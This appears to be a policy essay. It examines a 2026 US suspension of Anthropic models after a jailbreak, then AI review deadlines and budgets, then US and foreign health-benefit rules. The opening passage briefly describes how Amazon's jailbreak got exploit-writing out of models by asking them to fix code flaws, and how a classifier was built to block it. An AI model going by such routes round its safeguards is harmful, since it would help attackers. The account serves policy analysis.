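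Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw it, reported that he cited his legal powers without explaining why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). A senior official told Lawrence (2026) that the reason was Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, which he said had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Fear of foreign spies could justify restricting any very capable model, so it does not by itself explain why officials acted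 against this one on that day.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had never used this power before, and export specialists told Reuters that the rules do not control remote access, which is how most people use AI models. Even some supporters of export controls on AI were puzzled, because the order applied to allies as well as adversaries.

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried Amazon's tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

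The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had treated as grounds for a worldwide suspension.

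When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but a company whose main product is suspended cannot easily refuse.

### Two readings of the episode

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes approval by an agency such as the FDA but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. A formal agency has to base its decisions on specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals. In June 2026, by contrast, the public learned about the jailbreak from the press, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato calls voluntary testing "a licensing system in disguise" because it expects companies to submit to the tests for fear of retaliation.

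Sexton sees the episode as an argument for the mandatory review he proposes. He considers GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5 and asks whether officials would have suspended it after a similar phone call. Customers cannot know whether a suspension reflects a danger or a bad relationship with the White House. Cato also wants Congress to write a statute, but one limited to significant risks. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts.

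The episode shows that passing a government test does not protect a developer if other officials can reopen the question whenever they like, and that a promise not to require licences under one order does not stop officials from requiring them under another law. It is much weaker evidence about how a proper approval system would work, because officials were using a law written for exports to recall a product three days after it went on sale. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration at the time, so this case alone cannot show whether officials acted out of hostility or haste.

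A statute alone would not prevent a repeat. Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress largely exempted from the usual rules on court review of agency decisions. To provide the protection that Cato and Sexton want, a statute would have to impose specific requirements on officials, such as written evidence, reasons and a prompt hearing.

Written criteria might have helped, but Anthropic says there is no accepted way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has proposed scoring four things: how much the jailbreak adds to the capabilities of existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. But Anthropic also says the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix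 its flaws, which sounds easy to discover and repeat. An official would still have to decide how much each score mattered, but Anthropic could have seen which scores the official disputed.

### Thirty days in a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a single capability index. The median model to top the index has held first place for about seven weeks, so a 30-day review lasts about 60% as long as a typical lead. The 90 days in the draft order would have been almost twice as long as that lead.

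This comparison may overstate the harm from delay. If every developer waits 30 days, each lead starts and ends 30 days later but lasts just as long. Developers can also prepare a launch while officials test the model. A lead shrinks only if a rival avoids review or gets through it faster. If Larch would have led for seven weeks but waits 30 days for a voluntary review that its closest rival declines, it would lead for only 19 days. Voluntary review can therefore penalise the companies that cooperate, which is an argument that any review should be mandatory.

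Unexpected delays are harder to plan for than long delays that are known in advance. A developer can schedule a launch around a 30-day review, but Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 without warning.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

Legislators usually respond to slow reviewers by setting a deadline, and drug regulation provides the best evidence on the effects of deadlines. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that the FDA has used to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by a target date. It can still reject an application, and a drug is not approved automatically if the date passes without a decision.

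The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote about AI approval with Ezell, studied these deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they reported that approvals piled up shortly before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious type of warning. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimates were very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

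FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues published a correction but maintained that the deadlines were linked to safety problems. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

The link may not mean that haste caused the problems. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them may still be under review when the deadline approaches, and they may be riskier no matter when the agency approves them. The studies could adjust for some differences between drugs but could not assign deadlines at random.

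Deadlines may also be worthwhile even if they cause some mistakes. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Much of the benefit came from having more reviewers, and setting a deadline does not add reviewers. The balance could be worse for AI, because a patient takes a risky drug in the hope of a benefit, whereas a cyberattack aided by a model can harm people who never used the model.

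If CAISI or the NSA approved many AI models in the last few days of a 30-day review, Congress should ask whether those models later caused more incidents than others.

### Budgets and staff

CAISI would struggle to meet a tight deadline. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute now also runs the centre.

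Sexton puts CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. CAISI appears to have had a few dozen staff at most. UK AISI has reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. UK AISI had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025, and CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026. These counts are not enough to compare the two bodies' efficiency, because an evaluation can be anything from a few benchmarks to months of red-teaming.

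At the invented price of $3 million used earlier for a full case-by-case review, CAISI's $10 million would pay for three reviews a year. Applying the illustrative fixed list to twelve releases would cost $32 million, so a fixed list would not solve the shortage. Sexton wants Congress to give the centre at least $100 million a year, which would pay for 33 full reviews. That is small next to what developers spend on training, and they could pay for it through fees, as drug companies do. A $3 million fee would be trivial for OpenAI but might need to be lower for a start-up.

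Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered. It has far more money and some of the government's best hackers, so it is a sensible judge of cyber capability. But it has no comparable reputation in biology, and its secrecy would make a poor decision hard to detect.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

Some rules automatically allow a model's release if the reviewer has not finished by a deadline. The June order has this effect after 30 days, and the American AI Security Act would have the same effect after at most 60.

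A short deadline also limits which tests a reviewer can use. AISI's first round of automated tests took one or two weeks, so it would fit into either period. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, so a reviewer with 60 days would have four days left to recruit volunteers and analyse the results. Unless the developer had started the trial earlier, the reviewer would have to assess Larch's biological risks with quicker, less informative methods.

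Automatic release matters most when several models arrive together. Suppose reviewers can examine two models a month and developers release twelve a year at random times. In about one month a year, three or more would arrive, and at least one would get a hurried review or none. Developers often time their releases to answer a rival's, so such months would probably be more common. A developer with something to hide could also choose a busy month, or answer the reviewers' questions slowly.

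Until a 2016 reform, a company in the United States could start making a new chemical after 90 days if the EPA had taken no action. The reform ended this automatic release, which kept unreviewed chemicals off the market but left companies waiting when the EPA was short of reviewers. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time, partly because it had too few staff.

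The 2016 law has a useful compromise. If the EPA misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision. An AI law could do the same, or let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a certain date. Neither remedy would help much if the agency had too few people to do the work.

### Whether a fixed list would cure these faults

A fixed list would limit some kinds of abuse. If the law allowed a model to stay on sale unless a jailbreak unlocked at least five of twenty listed hacking tasks, Lutnick would have needed evidence of five. He could not legally have applied a stricter standard to Anthropic than to OpenAI. A list would also be easier for an agency as small as CAISI to apply.

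Fixing a test in advance gives companies certainty only if they know roughly what it measures and what score is too high. The June order uses a benchmark and a threshold, which are closer to a fixed list than to case-by-case judgement, but both are classified, so developers cannot predict the result with confidence. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that nobody outside the process will learn the criteria or the logic behind a decision.

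Writing the list gives officials and companies another chance to favour particular developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were able to comment on the draft framework before other companies saw it. A company that is good at resisting one kind of attack will want the list to emphasise that attack. This influence is harder to notice than a decision to suspend a named model, and it lasts until someone revises the list.

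When a list becomes outdated, officials may start granting exceptions. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American education law signed in 2002, required every state to bring all pupils up to a proficient level in reading and mathematics by 2014. The target was impossible to meet, and Congress was slow to amend it. From 2011 the Education Department offered to waive it for states that adopted policies the department preferred, including new ways of evaluating teachers. More than 40 states received waivers. The fixed target had left officials little choice, but they gained a great deal of power once almost every state needed their permission to escape it.

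The same could quickly happen to a list of AI tests. If models became so good at hacking that they all failed the hacking test, officials would have to block every new model, replace the test or waive it. Waiving it would be fastest, but a company that had criticised the government might wait longer for a waiver. The law could make such unequal treatment harder by requiring officials to give the same waiver to every developer in the same position and to publish their reasons. Case-by-case approval needs much the same safeguards.

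## Mandatory health benefits in the United States: a legal minimum and its updating

Before 2014, Americans who bought their own health insurance often found that it left out care they later needed. According to *With Essential Health Benefits at a Crossroads, Big Questions Linger*, an article from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms, 75% of policies sold to individuals did not cover maternity care and 45% did not cover treatment for addiction. Policies for small businesses often had similar gaps.

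Insurers had a financial reason to leave costly services out of their policies. Suppose 1,000 people hold policies that cover childbirth, and 50 have a baby each year at a cost of $20,000 per birth. Maternity cover then adds $1,000 to every annual premium. If a rival sells a policy without it, people who don't expect a baby can save $1,000 by switching. Once 500 have switched, the cost for those who remain doubles to $2,000, which gives more of them a reason to leave. When only 200 remain, it reaches $5,000, and the insurer will probably drop the benefit.

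Economists call this adverse selection. The Institute of Medicine's *Policy Foundations and Criteria for the EHB* (2012) distinguishes it from risk selection, in which an insurer designs its benefits to attract healthy people. An insurer that covered few cancer drugs, for example, would put off some of the customers who cost the most.

Buyers could not easily spot the gaps. The Institute of Medicine's *Resolving ACA Intent* (2012) describes how the Labor Department examined 3,200 documents from employers' health plans and often could not tell what the plans covered. A family comparing policies had little chance of doing better. About 73% of workers had plans whose documents did not mention kidney dialysis. Only 67% had documents that mentioned durable medical equipment, such as wheelchairs, yet a survey of employers found that 97% covered it to some degree.

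If every policy must cover childbirth, no insurer can undercut the others by dropping it, and buyers don't have to check for it. But the minimum raises the price for people who would have chosen a policy that covers less, and some of them may decide to buy no insurance. Congress therefore combined the minimum with subsidies and, until 2019, a tax penalty for going without insurance. Insurers with unusually healthy customers must also pay insurers with sicker ones.

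### What the Affordable Care Act requires

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) calls its minimum the "essential health benefits". Since 2014, most new policies for individuals and small employers have had to cover ten categories:

- outpatient care
- emergency services
- hospital stays
- maternity and newborn care
- mental health and addiction treatment
- prescription drugs
- rehabilitative and habilitative services and devices
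- laboratory services
- preventive care and the management of chronic disease
- children's services, including dental and eye care

Habilitative services help someone, such as a child who has not learned to speak, gain an ability for the first time, while rehabilitative services help someone recover a lost ability.

The categories leave many coverage questions unanswered. For example, a policy that covers "hospital stays" might or might not pay for weight-loss surgery. Congress therefore also required the benefits to be equal in scope to those of a "typical employer plan", and told the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) to work out the details. The Secretary also has to balance the categories and avoid discriminating by age, disability or expected length of life.

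The two standards do not fully match, because employers' plans often left out some of what the ten categories require, such as children's dental care. A typical plan therefore had to add benefits to meet the law. It was also unclear which employers were typical. About 98% of American firms with employees were small, but large firms employed 65% of the workers.

The ACA also bans annual and lifetime dollar limits on essential benefits and caps what patients pay for them each year. These protections extend to most large employers' plans, although such plans do not have to cover all ten categories. If such a plan covers cancer treatment, it cannot stop paying after the first million dollars. Insurers can still limit the number of visits, for example to 30 sessions of physiotherapy a year.

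### The Institute of Medicine's advice

Before writing the rules, HHS asked the Institute of Medicine, a non-profit that advised the government on health, how to define the package and revise it. The institute's committee proposed five tests for each service, device or drug. It should be safe; supported by good evidence that it works or, where evidence is lacking, part of a credible standard of care; better than existing treatments in a way that matters to patients; medical, not mainly social or educational; and worth its cost. The committee recommended excluding or significantly limiting any service that failed even one test. A new migraine drug that worked no better than an old one and cost four times as much would fail at least two.

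A benefit that passed all five could still be left out, because the package as a whole also had to be affordable, protect vulnerable patients and guard against the largest financial risks. The committee wanted officials to set a cost target first, based on what small employers typically paid, and then choose benefits that fitted within it. Otherwise, each addition might look worthwhile by itself while the total became too expensive for the people the law was meant to help.

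Maryland had tried something similar from 1993, when it capped the average premium for its standard small-business plan at 12% of the state's average wage, and later at 10%. About 98% of buyers paid for extra benefits, which suggests that the standard plan covered less than most of them wanted. But low-income families that rely on a subsidy may be unable to buy extras, so the contents of the minimum matter more to them.

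The committee also had to decide how detailed the list should be. The National Governors Association wanted broad categories, to leave room for competition and innovation. California's managed-care regulator warned that the broad categories in the state's law had left too much undecided, and that legislators had then passed many separate mandates to clarify them. The committee mostly sided with the regulator. It recommended as much detail as the best existing plan documents allowed, because dozens of state bodies would otherwise interpret the ten categories differently.

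Even a detailed list would not name every service. The most specific list the committee found, Oregon's for Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes), paired each covered condition with a treatment. The committee proposed that insurers cover a service their plan did not mention if it reasonably fell within one of the ten categories, was not expressly excluded, and was medically necessary for the patient. Radiation therapy, for example, would count as outpatient care even if the plan never named it.

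Finally, the committee recommended updating the package every year from 2016, with advice from a new national council. Over time, officials would make the package more specific and base it more closely on evidence, and they would offset the cost of additions.

### Benchmark plans

HHS proposed a quicker method in a December 2011 bulletin. Each state would pick an existing health plan as its benchmark, and insurers in the state would offer benefits substantially equal to that plan's. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that administers these rules, describes this history in its *Request for Information; Comprehensive Review of the Essential Health Benefits Framework* (2026).

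Each state had ten options for its benchmark plan: three small-business plans, three plans for state employees, three for federal employees and the largest commercial health maintenance organisation, a type of insurer that usually limits patients to its own network of doctors. If a state made no choice, its largest small-business plan became the benchmark. If the benchmark lacked one of the ten categories, the state had to fill the gap from another source.

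| | The committee's advice | What HHS did |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the package | A cost target based on small employers' premiums | The contents of an existing plan |
| Level of detail | National guidance, as specific as good plan documents | Whatever detail the chosen plan contained |
| Test for each service | Five criteria | None beyond the general legal standards |
| Benefits required by state law | The same criteria as any other benefit | Benefits required before 2012 generally counted as essential |
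| Revision | Every year, with a national advisory council | States could change their benchmarks when federal rules allowed |

The benchmark method had practical advantages. Insurers already knew how to price the plans, and states kept control over a politically difficult choice. But nobody had to justify with evidence why each benefit was included or left out. If an employer's plan had excluded hearing aids to save money in 2012, the state's legal minimum could exclude them too.

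Insurers can also depart from the benchmark by substituting one benefit for another in the same category, if an actuary certifies that the two have equal value and the state does not forbid it. For example, an insurer might offer fewer sessions of one therapy and more of another. Prescription drug benefits have their own rules and cannot be swapped this way. From 2020, states could also let insurers substitute benefits between categories. This could have weakened the guarantee that every category was adequately covered, and HHS later withdrew the option.

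### The record on updating

The ACA requires the Secretary to review the essential benefits periodically but sets no timetable. The review should cover whether patients have trouble getting care because of cost or gaps in coverage, whether medical evidence has changed, and how additions would affect costs. CHIR says that HHS had not carried out such a review in more than 12 years. However, CMS asked for comments on the subject in December 2022 in its *Request for Information; Essential Health Benefits*.

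HHS updated the plans that states could choose from, but only once. The benchmarks for 2014 to 2016 used plan designs from 2012, and those for 2017 onward used designs from 2014. Most states still use the 2017 versions, so many policies sold in 2026 follow what an employer's plan covered in 2014.

States have had more freedom to revise their benchmarks since 2020. At first they could copy another state's benchmark, borrow single categories of benefits from one, or assemble a new set of benefits. The new package could be no more generous than the 2017 benchmark or one of the alternatives available that year. A 2024 rule removed that limit and left assembling a new set of benefits as the only method. The new package now has to fall between the least and the most generous of the state's typical employer plans.

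Only 11 states and the District of Columbia have completed an update. Six expanded coverage of medicines that treat opioid addiction or reverse overdoses, and two expanded access to GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic. They were responding to an overdose epidemic and a major advance in treatment, the kinds of developments the law's review was supposed to detect. Residents of the other states depended on their insurers to cover such treatments voluntarily or on another law to require it.

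The process is also slow. Several more states, apparently including California and Utah, applied in May 2025 for changes to take effect in January 2027. In February 2026 CMS announced that it had paused its review of such applications while it reconsidered the whole framework, according to a law firm's summary, Groom's *CMS Issues 2027 HHS Notice Of Benefit And Payment Parameters Proposed Rule* (2026).

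CMS meanwhile narrowed what can count as essential. Its May 2026 rule, summarised in CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), bars insurers from counting routine dental care for adults as essential, which an earlier rule would have allowed from 2027. From 2028, most benefits that states have required since 2011 will also stop counting as essential, even if they are in the state's benchmark. States will have to pay for these benefits for people with plans that qualify for the ACA's insurance marketplaces.

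Suppose a state passed a law in 2018 requiring insurers to cover hearing aids. From 2028, the state would have to pay for that coverage or repeal the requirement. According to Groom's *CMS Issues 2027 HHS Notice Of Benefit And Payment Parameters Final Rule* (2026), the ban on dollar limits and the cap on patients' costs will also no longer apply to such benefits, so an insurer could stop paying after $1,000. CMS argues that states should bear the cost of their own additions, which otherwise falls on federal taxpayers and people who pay full premiums. That is a fair point, but the rule also penalises states that used mandates to fill gaps the federal government had never reviewed.

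Cities and advocacy groups have sued over parts of the rule. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland suspended eight of the rule's provisions, including higher limits on patients' costs, but not its changes to dental care and state mandates (*Order*, 2026).

### The 2026 review

In June 2026 CMS opened what it calls a comprehensive review of the essential benefits with a request for information (file code CMS-9874-NC). CMS cites changes in employers' coverage and medical care, and rising costs. It asks whether it should define a typical plan by its overall financial value instead of by a set of benefits, how much detail benchmarks need, and whether differences between states cause problems. It also asks whether to review the benefits on a regular cycle, such as every three to five years, or after an event such as a new treatment or a public health emergency. The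 request does not commit the government to any change.

CMS allowed 30 days for comments and received 179. CHIR reports that several commenters considered this too little time for such broad questions. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, said its members lacked ready access to some of the detailed data CMS wanted, and urged the agency to consult actuaries before going further. The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, warned CMS against picking out unusually limited employer plans and calling them typical.

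That warning concerns plans in which the employer pays claims itself instead of buying insurance. These plans cover more than half of people with employer coverage, but their terms are not public in the way insurers' terms are. CMS asks whether the current method gives these plans too little weight. The answer could raise or lower the legal minimum, and without a proper survey, officials would have considerable room to choose the answer they preferred.

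CHIR objects that the request focuses on premiums. Removing a benefit slightly lowers everyone's premium, but patients who need the treatment then pay its full price, without the annual cap on their costs. Much of the growth in premiums also comes from higher medical prices, which affect even plans that don't have to cover the ten categories. Still, some people will buy insurance only if the premium is low enough, which is why the Institute of Medicine's committee wanted a cost limit. CMS can justify asking about affordability, but it cannot judge the effect of a cut from premiums alone.

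### The preventive-services rule

Preventive care has a separate list that updates automatically. The ACA requires most private health plans, including those of large employers, to cover certain preventive services without charging the patient. The list includes services that the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, has graded A or B. The Institute of Medicine counted 45 such services when it advised HHS. Other parts of the list come from a vaccine committee and guidelines for women's and children's health.

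A plan must follow a recommendation from the first plan year that starts at least a year after the recommendation is issued. In June 2019 the Task Force gave an A grade to PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection, and most plans had to cover it free from January 2021. No state had to apply for a change, and HHS did not have to write a new rule. But the Task Force does not consider cost when it grades a service, so its list lacks the budget limit that the Institute of Medicine wanted for the essential benefits.

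Because the recommendations have legal force, the experts who make them exercise government power. Braidwood Management, a Christian-owned company in Texas that objected to covering PrEP, and other plaintiffs argued that this power made the Task Force's members principal officers of the United States. The Constitution requires the president to nominate such officers and the Senate to confirm them, but the Secretary of HHS had appointed the members. A federal appeals court agreed with the plaintiffs in 2024.

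The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the members are inferior officers, whom the Secretary may appoint, because the Secretary supervises them. He can remove them at will and can review and block a recommendation before it takes effect. By law, members must be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The majority read this as protecting their judgement when they write a recommendation, but not their jobs or the recommendation's legal force. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had never given the Secretary the power to appoint them.

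The decision preserved free preventive care but confirmed that a politician controls the experts' list. Less than three weeks earlier, the Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee. In July 2025 he postponed a meeting of the Task Force. A Secretary who disliked a recommendation could block it, or replace the members and wait for a different one. The same power would let a Secretary correct a serious mistake by the panel, and voters can hold the administration responsible for how the Secretary uses it.

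### Medical necessity and appeals

Even when a plan covers a service, the insurer generally pays only if the treatment is medically necessary for that patient. The ACA has no single definition of medical necessity, so its meaning comes mainly from insurance contracts and state law. A typical definition requires the treatment to follow accepted medical standards, suit the patient's condition and not be mainly for convenience. An insurer may therefore approve back surgery for one person and refuse it for another with the same policy and the same pain, because only the first has already tried physiotherapy.

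Insurers make this decision first, sometimes before treatment and sometimes after the bill arrives. A patient who disagrees can ask the insurer to reconsider. If it refuses again, the ACA gives the patient a right to external review by an independent organisation with medical expertise, whose decision binds the insurer. Under the federal rules, the patient has four months to request this review, and the reviewer normally has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case.

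External review covers questions of medical judgement, such as whether a treatment is necessary or still experimental, but a reviewer cannot add a benefit to the policy. A patient whose plan excludes hearing aids will usually lose even if every doctor agrees that she needs them, so the wording of the benchmark determines which disputes a reviewer can settle.

Insurers selling plans through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied 73 million of 392 million in-network claims in 2023, or 19%, according to an analysis of the insurers' reports by KFF, a health research organisation. Denial rates ranged from 1% to 54% across insurers. Only 6% of the denials were attributed to a lack of medical necessity, and 16% to an excluded service. The largest group, 34%, was labelled only "other", so the public cannot tell how many decisions depended on medical judgement. Some denials also concern paperwork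 that a hospital can correct and resubmit, so the patient may never go without care.

Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials to their insurers, which reversed 44% of the denials appealed, or fewer than one in 200 of all these denials. External reviews are much rarer than these appeals. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office cited an insurance trade association's study in which external reviewers had overturned about 40% of the denials they examined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to persist, so the 40% figure can't be applied to all denials. The right to an external review does little for patients who don't know about it or are too ill to pursue it.

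## Closed and open benefit packages in other countries' health systems

Every benefit package needs a default for treatments that nobody has ruled on yet. In a closed package, insurers cover only the services on a list, so they don't cover a new treatment until someone adds it. In an open package, the law sets a general criterion, and insurers cover whatever meets it unless someone excludes it. The American package mixes the two, with broad categories whose contents come from an existing plan. Germany, Israel, Colombia and the Netherlands have clearer defaults.

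| System | Default for a new service | Who decides | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, doctors' practices | Not covered | Federal Joint Committee | About two years |
| Germany, hospitals | Covered | Federal Joint Committee | Normally up to three years |
| Israel | Not covered | Government, advised by a public committee | One round a year |
| Colombia | Not covered until a 2015 law, covered since | Health ministry, or a judge for one patient | Ten days for a judge |
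| Netherlands, most care | Covered if it meets the "state of science and practice" | Insurers, with checks by a national institute | No formal decision in most cases |
| Netherlands, very expensive hospital drugs | Not covered during a review | Health minister | 14 months in one well-known case |

### Germany's two rules

Nearly nine in ten Germans belong to the statutory health insurance system. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), in which associations of doctors, dentists, hospitals and insurers negotiate, decides which new methods the system covers. A "method" here is a procedure led by a doctor, often using a medical device, and drugs have separate rules.

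Olberg, Fuchs and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evidence-based decision-making for diagnostic and therapeutic methods* that whether insurers pay for a new method by default depends on where the patient receives it. Insurers don't pay for a new method in a doctor's practice until the G-BA permits it, but they pay for it in a hospital until the G-BA prohibits it. For example, a hospital could immediately offer insured patients a new laser treatment supported by one small, promising trial, while a doctor's practice would have to wait for the G-BA's permission.

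Parliament chose the hospital rule to give patients quick access to new treatments. The G-BA reviews a hospital method only if an entitled organisation requests it, and by then hospitals have often used the method for years. The outpatient rule has an exception for patients with a life-threatening illness and no standard treatment. According to *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines*, signs of a possible benefit are enough in these cases, whereas the courts normally expect randomised trials.

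*Methodenbewertungsverfahrensverordnung* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2020), a health ministry regulation, sets deadlines for reviewing outpatient methods that add up to about 22 months. The G-BA has three months to commission a review of the evidence, and the reviewers have a year to finish it. Drafting a decision may take up to three months, outsiders get at least four weeks to comment, and considering their comments may take up to three more months. Hospital reviews should normally end within three years.

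A slow review therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. Liposuction for lipoedema, a painful build-up of fat that mostly affects women's legs, shows how long patients can wait when a treatment needs permission first. Patients' representatives asked for a review in 2014. The G-BA found the evidence insufficient and ordered a trial, then allowed temporary cover for the most severe cases from 2020. It approved the treatment for all stages of the disease only in 2025.

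Stents for narrowed arteries in the brain show the danger of waiting for a prohibition. An American trial stopped enrolling patients in 2011 because 14.7% of those who received a stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those who received only medical treatment. The G-BA did not restrict the stents to exceptional cases until 2016.

### Trials and high-risk devices

Before 2012, the G-BA could not order a trial when it had too little evidence. It had to rely on tests run by others, such as the insurers' large pilot projects on acupuncture. In the trial for chronic back pain, 48% of patients improved with acupuncture, 44% with needles placed in the wrong spots and 27% with standard care. In 2006 the G-BA approved acupuncture for back pain and arthritis of the knee but not for headaches.

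A law that took effect in 2012 created a middle category for methods whose benefit is unproven but that have the "potential" to be a useful alternative. The G-BA can order a trial of such a method, and insurers help pay for it. According to the hospital federation's journal, das Krankenhaus (2024), the G-BA can do this only if nobody else is already conducting or firmly planning a study of the method.

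This category also made it harder to prohibit methods in hospitals. The G-BA can now exclude a method only if it lacks potential, for example because it is harmful or ineffective. Exclusion also needs a two-thirds majority, while a simple majority is enough to include a method. Olberg and colleagues, some of whom worked for the G-BA, call this a reversal of the burden of proof. They report that the G-BA had selected twelve methods for trials by 2017, but none of the trials had begun. The reasons included trouble with financing and a complicated application process.

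In 2015 parliament partly closed the hospital package for the riskiest devices. *Assessments according to §137h SGB V*, published by IQWiG, the institute that reviews evidence for the G-BA, describes the procedure. When a hospital first applies for extra payment for a method based on a highly invasive device, it must also send the G-BA the available evidence. The G-BA publishes the submission within two weeks, and other hospitals and manufacturers then have four weeks to add to it. Within three months, the G-BA must decide whether the evidence proves that the method is beneficial, or that it is harmful or ineffective. If the evidence proves neither, the G-BA usually orders a trial.

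The procedure applies only to methods with a new scientific concept, meaning they work differently from existing hospital methods or treat a different condition. The governing parties had promised to cover all high-risk devices. By March 2017, only eight methods had qualified.

### What German hospitals adopted

*Implementation of innovative medical technologies in German inpatient care* (Dreger, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the use of 21 new hospital technologies between 2005 and 2017 with the randomised trials available each year. A technology counted as widespread once it reached 16% of the patients who might receive it. For 16 of the 21, no trial of acceptable quality existed when hospitals started using them, yet 13 became widespread.

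The researchers found the opposite problem, good evidence but little use, in only 8% of the years they could classify. This suggests that hospitals did not need encouragement to adopt new methods faster. Hospitals used one type of drug-coated balloon in three cases in 2008 and in a total of 18,318 by 2017, although the researchers found no randomised trial of it.

In all, hospitals treated about 700,000 cases with technologies that still lacked rigorous support at the end of the period. Almost half of these cases involved one technique, using citrate to stop blood from clotting during dialysis. Early trials had supported it, but later ones conflicted. The unproven technologies were not necessarily harmful, and some may well turn out to be useful.

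*Utilization of innovative medical technologies in German inpatient care* (Eckhardt, Felgner and colleagues, 2023) examined 25 technologies. The researchers found no randomised trial for six of them, and for some others the first trial results appeared up to nine years after hospitals began using the technology. But evidence had some influence. Use tended to grow as favourable studies accumulated, and use of a dissolvable heart stent fell after unfavourable studies and safety warnings. This study comes from the same project as the first and covers many of the same technologies, so it is not independent confirmation.

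Early use could be worthwhile if it produced better evidence, but most hospitals took no part in producing it. *Mind the (research) gap* looked at 13 technologies and found that, for 12 of them, 0.3% to 29.4% of the hospitals using the technology were also involved in research on it. For the other, a heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel, the figure was 60.7%.

### Israel's annual round

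Israel's National Health Insurance Law took effect in 1995 and entitles every resident to a "health basket", a list of services that four competing health plans must provide. *Priority setting in health care* explains that the government adopted the services the largest plan already offered as the first list. Since 1998, the government has set aside extra money each year for additions.

Anyone can propose an addition to the benefit package, including companies, doctors and ordinary citizens. Requests arrive between January and March, and the health plans begin to cover the successful ones the following year, according to *The reimbursement process in three national healthcare systems*. A drug whose main trial is published in April misses that year's round and has to wait until the next January to apply. Even if its first request succeeds, cover begins the January after that, about 21 months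 after the trial was published.

Health ministry staff first remove requests that need no assessment, such as those for services already in the basket. They then assess the rest for safety, effectiveness, cost and number of patients, and medical societies rank the proposals in their own fields. The ministers of health and finance appoint a public committee of 17 to 20 members for one year to make the final recommendations. It includes doctors, officials, representatives of the health plans, and members of the public with backgrounds in subjects such as ethics, religion and law.

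In the 2010 round, the committee had 300 million shekels (about $85 million) for 430 candidates that would together have cost more than a billion. *Which health technologies should be funded?* reports that it added 61, about one in seven. By design, the committee cannot approve everything that works. A cancer drug may have to compete with a hearing device for children, and most candidates in a typical year have been rejected before.

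*The shaping of pharmaceutical governance* criticises this competition for pushing the medical question into the background, at least in public. Much of the debate is about each candidate's likely cost over the next few years, which is very uncertain. Suppose the committee has 50 million shekels left and expects 500 patients to need a drug that costs 100,000 shekels per patient a year. The drug just fits the budget, but if 1,000 patients turn out to need it, it will cost twice as much, and the committee might have preferred something else had it known.

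The fixed sum limits how much new services add to public spending each year, but people who need a rejected drug may still pay for it themselves. Richer patients can do so more easily.

### Colombia's move from a list to exclusions

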